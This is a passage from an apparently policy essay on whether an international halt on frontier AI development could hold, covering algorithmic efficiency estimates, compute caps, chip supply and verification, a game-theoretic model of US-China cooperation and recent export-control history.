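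*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms, and concludes that the effective compute behind the largest training runs grows about tenfold a year. A halt could stop the growth in investment fairly easily, since it takes large sums of money and large buildings, but algorithms can improve without either.

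### How fast methods improve

Nobody can observe g directly, so researchers estimate it from released models in one of two ways. They can pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Or they can fit a statistical model that relates compute, ability and release date across many systems.

The best-known estimate comes from a statistical model that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. It covers 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Ho and colleagues found that developers could match an earlier model's performance with half the compute after about 8.4 months, though the data fit anything from 4.5 to 14.3 months (the 95% confidence interval). The central estimate makes g about 2.7. Most people round this to 3. *The Price of Progress* (2025)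 also estimates about 3, based on the falling cost of running open models on benchmarks, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6.

Some newer estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws lines through the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and gets 16× or 60× per year, depending on how one averages the lines. It forecast about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter compares the published estimates and estimates about 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

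The intervals are this wide because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy for new models, so they can't measure progress over long periods. Fitting a trend line to a handful of models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a 244-million-fold (5¹²) gain in efficiency. Statistical models avoid such results but need stronger assumptions. Parker Whitfill has criticised one such model for assuming that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the growth rate could be as much as nine times lower.

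The high estimates also mostly measure how fast developers catch up with abilities that others have already reached. Catching up is easier because developers can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT and needed only 3% of the compute. Developers can't distil a model that doesn't exist yet, so a g of 20 may be a fair guide to how fast the compute needed to match last year's best abilities falls, but a poor one to how fast a secret project could move beyond the frontier.

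*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) similarly finds that more compute explains most of the progress at the frontier, while the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers. A cap on compute would thus be much more effective against superintelligence than against abilities that frontier models already have.

### Gains that depend on scale

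Some evidence also suggests that progress would slow if developers could not build larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the modern features of a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most features saved less than half of the compute. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from an older network type called the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

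Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain in compute efficiency for small models between 2012 and 2023 at less than 100-fold, even including improvements they had not tested. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period. To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. When the researchers extrapolated to the large models of 2023, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together accounted for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

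A 100-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, the slower rate in the example. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a cap on compute would never lose its effect, because models stop improving once compute stops growing, however good the algorithms get.

The cap would probably not hold that well. It allows runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, a million times larger than the biggest in these experiments (at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP). According to Epoch AI's essay, the extrapolation implies a gain of about 2.23 a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP, though the results may not hold so far outside the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Developers would also adapt, because a cap would give the best-funded laboratories more reason than they have had so far to look for methods that work especially well in small runs.

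The table shows how long the cap would hold against an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Basis | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap of 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | A very effective research ban (invented) | 48 years | 97 years |
| 1.5 | Upper limit for small models, 2012–2023 | 11.4 years | 22.7 years |
| 2.23 | Extrapolation to 10²³ FLOP | 5.7 years | 11.5 years |
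| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 | Essay in Epoch AI's newsletter | 2 years | 4 years |
| 20 | MIRI's forecast | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |

Lowering the cap a hundredfold doubles the time in every row. It would also be much more intrusive, because inspectors would have to watch clusters of fewer than 16 H100s, including many that belong to universities and ordinary companies. Slowing research can add more time. Under the higher cap, a ban that reduced g from 3 to 1.5 would add about seven years, and one that reduced it to 1.1 would add 44.

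### Whether governments could suppress the research

Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors could keep track of the few thousand researchers at the leading companies, but a researcher who left one of these companies could continue the research with very little equipment.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), a researcher at MIRI, catalogued 36 improvements that Meta and DeepSeek had used to train their open models and estimated how much compute the original experiments had taken. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which sixteen H100s could do in about 40 minutes. Nine of the 36 improvements took hardly any compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without training whole models.

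If regulators had limited each set of experiments to the compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they would have blocked only about half of the algorithmic improvements. A limit of eight H100 chips would have had about the same effect. Barnett concludes that compute caps by themselves are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Caps might do somewhat more than this. The estimates leave out failed experiments and many of the later tests that showed whether an improvement worked in large models. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says many ideas look good at small scale but fail at larger scale. The study also covers only methods that companies made public. The compute used to develop new improvements has grown about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips have become cheaper. If that continued until 2028, a typical improvement would take about 10²⁴ FLOP.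 Either the easy improvements are running out, or researchers use more compute because they have more. A cap would slow research much more in the first case.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can replace compute. In a version of its model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, more labour could hardly make up for a lack of compute. But labour can replace much more compute if researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

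A long halt would therefore need legal limits on research as well as on compute. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such limits to hold AI back for more than a few months (*The Closing Window*, 2026). But researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them away from classified research. However, there are few top researchers, so other governments might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project.

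Governments could probably stop publication more easily than research itself. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, explain that the final training run follows a long and expensive search for methods that work. A secret project that can read other people's results avoids much of the cost of that search. Secrecy already seems to keep some methods scarce. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same ability, while progress shared by the whole field came to only 7.5-fold over the period. But a ban on publication could not withdraw the Transformer and thousands of other methods already published. Barnett lists algorithmic progress among the changes that are almost impossible to reverse.

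### When AI does the research

The best public evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

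According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

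The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. It ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Many of the tasks had clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised only that so many people, including METR's own team, had expected less.

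These findings undermine the assumption behind MIRI's treaty that existing models cannot speed up AI research much. If AI now doubles the speed at which methods improve, a g of 3 becomes 9, and the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP holds for 2.1 years instead of 4.2. METR measured overall progress rather than g, so this calculation is only an illustration. But governments that started a halt today would probably have to control some uses of the best existing models as well as the training of new ones.

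When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, which also speeds up progress. Tadepalli (2026) counts this extra compute separately in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* and finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This makes limits on research compute look more useful.

Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

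labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

This formula can be used to estimate how much a secret project would gain from AI researchers. Plan A's secret Chinese project has about 1/200 of the frontier's research compute. With the same amount of labour as the frontier companies, it would work at about 1/11 of their speed. To keep up, it would need about 76 times as much labour as they have, and AI labour also requires chips. If the formula is roughly right, a shortage of chips would still slow a secret project after AI had taken over the research.

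### Models that anyone can download

A model is much harder to control once someone has trained it. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that a company may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Nobody has found a way for a company to prove to other governments that it has deleted every copy of a model, even one it never published. Training spreads copies over many chips, and engineers save earlier versions. Barnett therefore argues that a halt should begin before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to watch every cluster large enough to run it. METR's evidence suggests there may be little or no time left to begin a halt before then.

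Open models also give a secret project a better starting point. The treaty allows up to 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks, and smaller clusters would not be routinely monitored. Enforcement would depend on informants and intelligence services, or on lower limits for unmonitored chips.

Eventually, though, a secret project would run out of other people's work to use. According to Epoch AI, a laboratory with little compute can keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking them. During a halt, the leaders would stop advancing, so a secret project that caught up with them would have nothing left to copy.

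*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) presents an economic model in which followers learn from the leader's discoveries. A country six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from those discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because there is less to learn as the gap closes. These numbers come from a scenario, not from measurements. Even so, the slowdown is a real advantage of stopping the leader's work over only trying to keep rivals from catching up.

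### Training across many sites

A developer can also spread a training run over several sites, and large companies and small groups continue to publish research on how to do this efficiently. The treaty's cap covers the whole run wherever the chips are, so a split run that exceeded it would still be illegal, but inspectors would have more trouble noticing it.

Barnett suggests that governments could respond by lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters, restricting their memory, looking for suspicious data traffic or relying on intelligence services. A skilled opponent might get around some of these measures, and a lower size limit would subject many harmless users to inspection. But distributed training still needs chips, so the danger depends mainly on how many are outside the monitored sites. Governments can reduce that number even if distributed training keeps improving.

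### Existing chips and new ones

That number will probably be larger the longer governments wait. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, about 20 times the computing power of the cluster that trained Grok 4.

Epoch AI reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. A search that missed 1.5% of the world's chips, the share in Plan A, would have missed the equivalent of 300,000 H100s at the end of 2025. After another year of growth at that rate, the same percentage would be equivalent to 780,000.

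Ownership may become more concentrated at the same time. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world total has grown, and that the top laboratories may have a much larger share within a few years. Governments would then find most of the capacity owned by fewer companies. But Barnett warns that the number of chips in smaller countries is also growing rapidly. A secret project needs a certain number of chips, however small a share of the world total that is.

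A growing supply of chips can make a halt easier to break, even if every government declares its chips. In Gan's model, compute continues to double every six months while both countries comply. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier, but if it starts two years later, it needs only 5.7 months, although the gap in ability is the same. The other country then has less time to detect the breakout and respond. A halt that is meant to last should therefore limit chip production as well as chip use.

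Governments have a much better chance of controlling chip factories than algorithms. A researcher can use a new algorithm the same day they read about it, but nobody can build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine from a published paper. Barnett thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. A cheap process that didn't need a giant factory would make this form of control ineffective, but he considers one unlikely in the near term.

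China is the main exception. Huawei, the only Chinese company among the five in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, does not depend on TSMC. Its manufacturing chain still looks small in 2026, judging by the size of its data centre at Horinger. But a halt would have to include China's factories, because foreign suppliers could not cut off chips that China makes for itself.

Inspectors would also have to count those chips very accurately, because small errors can add up during a long halt. Suppose Chinese factories made the equivalent of a million H100s a year (an invented figure) and officials diverted 2% of them. After five years the officials would have 100,000, as many as xAI used to train Grok 4. Chips diverted from factories in Taiwan or the United States would add up in the same way.

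If inspectors did control every factory, hidden chips would wear out and their owners could not replace them. Suppose half of them fail every five years. A secret project's hardware then shrinks by about 13% a year, but better methods outweigh the loss if g is above 1.15. At g = 1.5, the project's effective compute still grows by about 31% a year, or tenfold in less than nine years. At g = 1.1, it shrinks by about 4% a year. An indefinite halt needs secret projects to weaken over time like this, but g would be that low only if governments had brought AI research almost to a standstill.

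## Whether rival states would comply, and catch cheating in time

Inspectors can count chips only where a government lets them in. A lasting halt would therefore depend on the United States and China wanting it enough to open their data centres to each other. Each would also have to detect a breakout, an advance past the agreed limit, in time to respond.

### Two versions of the rivalry

A country's incentive to cheat on a pause depends on whether it faces a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, it does better by continuing development whatever its rival does, even though both countries would prefer a joint pause to a race. In an assurance game, it prefers to pause if its rival does, and continues only because it fears the rival will.

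Gan's formula for the stakes can produce either game. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole control of the most advanced AI is worth another 4. Each country expects half of that 4 if both pause or both advance. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A joint pause is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while advancing alone is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

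If one state advancing alone carries a 20% risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Raising only that risk to 40% makes it an assurance game.

| What the two countries do | Payoff to the first country: prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to the first country: assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It advances, its rival pauses | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| It pauses, its rival advances | 0.6 | 0.4 |

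In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by advancing whether its rival pauses (a payoff of 3.2 rather than 2.5) or advances (1.0 rather than 0.6), so both advance and get 1.0. In the assurance game, advancing alone is worth less than a joint pause, so neither country has a reason to break the pause if it trusts its rival to keep it. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the risk of advancing alone passes 34%.

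An assurance game can still end in a race. With the numbers in the table, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to pause too. An essay in Fortune (2026) compares the United States and China to hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. Hunting together and hunting alone are both stable, so the hunters can end up with only rabbits. The essay warns that a country that overestimates the threat from the other side could set off an escalating spiral.

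*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), adds that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The first claim depends on the second because, as Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

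Even with good verification, Martin and Kelly's conclusion would be false for a leader who thought he could probably control a superintelligence, or for one who cared enough about winning. If sole control is worth 10 instead of 4, advancing alone is worthwhile until the risk passes 45%. If control is worth less than 2, a country should pause whatever its rival does, and nobody needs a treaty. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled away in AI suggests a value well above 2.

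The two governments may have different incentives. Suppose American leaders put the risk of disaster from one country advancing alone at 40% and Chinese leaders put it at 20%. China would then gain by cheating, the United States would expect it to cheat, and both would race. An agreement therefore needs verification unless both governments fear that risk enough to comply without it. Verification can make an agreement work even if each government would cheat if it thought it could get away with it.

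### What inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed possible verification methods, assuming that a well-resourced state would try to defeat them. They favour tracking chips over relying on finding secret data centres, because only a few factories make the chips. These centres may be hard to detect, and a developer could link many small ones for a single training run.

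Each government would declare its chips. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that no one removed any. This takes no new technology and could begin as soon as both governments allowed it.

Chips that reported their own location would save inspectors some of these visits. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show the farthest it could be from each one. If an answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server, since no signal travels faster than light. But the chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else. Existing chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

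Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. In a method called compute accounting, the owner logs all the work its chips do, and inspectors check the log. The owner has to show that the chip-hours missing from the log are too few for a forbidden training run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's treaty, takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s at full speed. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so its owner would have to account for more than 99.96% of them. Dean and Larsen designed their auditing for a looser agreement, and its 6% error would leave enough chip-hours at this one site for nearly 190 forbidden runs a year.

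Inspectors could test the log by re-running a random sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. If 1% of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. If only 0.03% were false, inspectors would need a sample of about 10,000 for the same chance. They would also need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the code and data, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve.

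It may be easier to restrict the connections between chips. During a training run, chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of 128 but allow very little data to pass between groups. The owner could then serve customers but not train a large model efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But the site could still run thousands of copies of an existing model, and those copies could be doing AI research.

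A more ambitious plan is to attach a secure processor to every AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the log and control which other chips the chip communicated with. A sealed case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

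An agreement that allowed some new models, as Plan A does, would require governments to test each other's models too. The tester has to be sure that the model being tested is the one the company uses, and the company has to be sure that the tester will not copy it. Some Nvidia chips can already run a test in a sealed part of the hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved. This protection may not stop a determined state, and researchers still lack reliable tests for many of the properties that matter.

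Inspectors could interview staff to find out whether a government has moved its best engineers to a secret project, which cameras cannot show. Governments could also protect people who report violations. Scher and Thiergart expect both interviews and whistleblower protections to work well, partly because they have a strong precedent. Intelligence services would look for anything a government had not declared. They could probably find a single site with 10,000 H100 chips, but it would be much harder to catch a state that spread the same chips across a hundred ordinary buildings.

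Inspectors, cameras, interviews and spies could start work immediately, but in late 2024 most of the more technical methods still needed years of research. Scher and Thiergart remain fairly optimistic because physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector who can check a data centre's equipment in person does not need chips that report their own location.

Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also make a country less secure. An inspector who knows where every data centre is, and how its owner guards it, has most of the information a saboteur or thief would want. The less intrusive methods would reduce this risk, but they are not ready.

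### The critical response window

Monitoring can prevent cheating without catching every violation, but it must make cheating too risky to be worthwhile and be acceptable to both countries. Gan combines these two requirements to work out the shortest response window that can support a pause, where the response window is the time a complying country has to detect a breakout and respond before it is too late.

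Suppose a country secretly resumes development while its rival complies, and monitoring finds proof of this m times a month on average. The proof is useful only if it arrives within w months, while there is still time to respond, so the probability that the country isn't caught in time is e^(−mw).

If it gets away with it, it receives 3.2. If the rival finds out in time, the rival restarts its own programme, and both are back in a race worth 1.0. The rival will carry out this threat because it would get only 0.6 by waiting. Cheating does not pay if

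3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

Rearranging gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, so

mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

With a shorter window, the countries need more intensive monitoring. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 × m, in the same units as the payoffs. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for an m above 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556, which means one discovery every 18 months on average. The shortest workable window is therefore

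w = 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

If the window is shorter than this, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs the benefit of the pause, and at least one country prefers to race.

Gan sets the window equal to the time the weaker country would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped. That time shrinks during a pause because computing power keeps growing.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries per month needed to deter cheating | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
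|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so after two years both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. In this example, voluntary cooperation can last 18.9 months, until the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months.

### Deterrence that usually fails to catch anyone

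Cheating would raise a country's payoff by 0.7 if it succeeded (from 2.5 to 3.2) and lower it by 1.5 if it failed. It is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of getting away with it is above 68% (1.5/2.2), so deterrence can work even when cheating would probably succeed.

Even if both countries paid as much for monitoring as they were willing to, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed 51% of the time. Reducing this to 10% would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires, and the countries would agree to that only if the cost of monitoring fell by about 70%.

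These odds could be acceptable if every government weighed its choices as calmly as the ones in the model. But a halt on superintelligence also has to hold against a leader who overrates his chances or cares only about winning. Such a leader would cheat, and he would probably succeed. MIRI's treaty would fail if even one violation led to superintelligence, so it would require much stronger monitoring than is needed to deter a rational government.

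### What moves the date

The date of 18.9 months changes a great deal with the assumptions, and Gan presents the inputs as illustrative.

| Change to the example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 months |
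| Both countries do the same safety research, and each verifies the other's | 25.5 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| The leader would win 60% of the control in a race instead of half | 2.9 months |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

Cheaper monitoring makes the biggest difference. At half the cost, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, a country that started cheating could not catch up before the planned three-year pause ended. Cheaper monitoring could even make an agreement work between countries with equal computing power. The follower would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast at the original cost but slow enough at half of it.

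Safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. In Gan's simulations, a three-year pause is about a third less likely to end in catastrophe if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. In the example, this reduces the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less to gain by cheating and will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Governments would also have to check the safety research, but the inspectors who monitor the pause might be able to do that too.

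None of these changes makes the pause permanent. As long as computing power keeps growing, the catch-up time falls towards zero, and cooperation eventually ends unless monitoring gets cheaper just as quickly. The catch-up time falls by about half in the first two years and, in the long run, by about half every year. If governments stopped all growth in computing power when the pause began, the catch-up time would stay at about 15 months in the model, though in reality better methods could still shorten it.

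### Assumptions behind the result

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values placed on survival and control. The monitoring cost of 27 is also a guess, and it matters just as much. Governments can therefore use the result to identify what to find out and which terms would make an agreement last longer, but not to predict when an agreement would fail.

In the model, being overtaken also counts as a decisive defeat, which it might not be. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full three years. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that beats top human experts, in month 39.6. Overtaking is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to launch a cyberattack on the leader's programme. If only finishing first matters, a country could safely accept a much longer pause.

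Other simplifications affect the date too. Gan gives the follower 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader, however long the pause has lasted. If that window shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation may last only 12.4 months. The model also leaves out the false alarms that real inspectors would sometimes raise. On the other hand, the countries decide only once, so they can't reward or punish each other later. Governments that expected to renew an agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating.

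The example's most awkward assumption is that a country that discovers cheating will restart the race, because a race is risky but better than losing. Gan also tried a version in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe and a full three-year pause has only a 2.3% chance. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

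Too little fear of a race also weakens a pause. If a race has a 28% chance of ending in catastrophe, the countries value the pause so little that they stop paying for enough monitoring almost immediately. An agreement that relies on the threat of a renewed race therefore works best between governments that are worried but not terrified. If leaders believed, as Yudkowsky does, that superintelligence would kill everyone, they would need a different punishment for cheating, such as sanctions or an attack.

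### What the governments have agreed so far

The United States and China agreed in 2026 to discuss the dangers of AI, but neither has offered to limit its own frontier development. After Xi visited the White House in September, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Their statements were almost identical, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

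Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. She compares them to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which made rivals less secretive and accidental escalation less likely. They could be useful in a crisis, but an incident channel depends on governments reporting their own accidents, and a government with a secret project would be unlikely to reveal it there.

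Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden covered only the use of nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention the new agreement, but reports Xi's more general call for the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control.

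Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the military agreement. He is probably right, because neither government wants a machine to start a war, and each has a reason to keep its promise as long as it expects the other to. The agreement is therefore close to an assurance game, while frontier development looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and his government had tightened China's access to advanced chips earlier that week. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

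China's leaders have their own reasons to want limits on AI, including protecting the Communist Party's hold on power. But as Lonergan notes, their latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Zhang Yue, in Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation*, thinks it unrealistic to expect either country to stop competing in frontier models or advanced chips. Zhang would limit cooperation to areas such as safety standards, crisis communication and basic science.

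Beijing may also suspect that a halt is another way to contain China, because it would preserve the American lead. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes each country as seeing the other as the problem. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and would threaten trade restrictions to get China to accept a more equal deal.

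Gan's example suggests that this suspicion could determine how long an agreement lasts. If the leader could expect 60% of the control in a race, the follower would gain so little from a pause that cooperation would end within three months. Letting China catch up in computing power would not solve the problem, because a follower with as many chips as the leader could break out of the agreement too quickly. Negotiators would have to offer China a fair share of the benefits while keeping it from catching up quickly, and Chinese officials would probably call the second part containment.

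Britain has made the broadest diplomatic proposal. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the announcement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

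The independent checks could give inspectors useful practice, but none of the four subjects is a limit on how capable AI may become. Britain has far too few chips to affect the AI race by stopping its own companies, so the compact's value depends on whether the United States and China sign it. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, shortly before Britain takes over the G20 presidency.

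## Whether export controls and sanctions keep working

If a state refuses to join a halt, other governments can try to deny it what it needs to build frontier AI. American chip controls on China are the best test so far of how well this works. The controls were meant to keep the United States ahead rather than to stop AI, but a coalition enforcing a halt would withhold the same chips and face the same smugglers.

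### Four years of changing rules

Before 2022, the US government generally tried to keep China one or two generations behind in important technologies. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, changed the goal to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026). In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A year later, its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to more equipment and to the fast memory that AI chips need.

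In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and restricted exports of some model weights. Companies and allied governments protested. On 13 May, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). In April it had halted sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, but it reversed that decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, according to RANE (2025), Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China in return for licences.

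In December 2025, Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Officials had previously refused such sales by default. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they would consider each application on its merits, and the Federal Register text limits shipments to China to half of what American customers receive. AI Frontiers calculated that this could still allow 2 million H200s. China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so sales on that scale would have doubled its computing power.

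Very few of these chips reached China. Beijing discouraged companies from completing their orders, while American rules required buyers to show that they had adequate security and would not use the chips for military purposes (Reuters, quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*). Grunewald (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026) estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November. The true number may be higher, because a few days later Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in a single quarter, enough for about 70,000 chips at the H100's launch price. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

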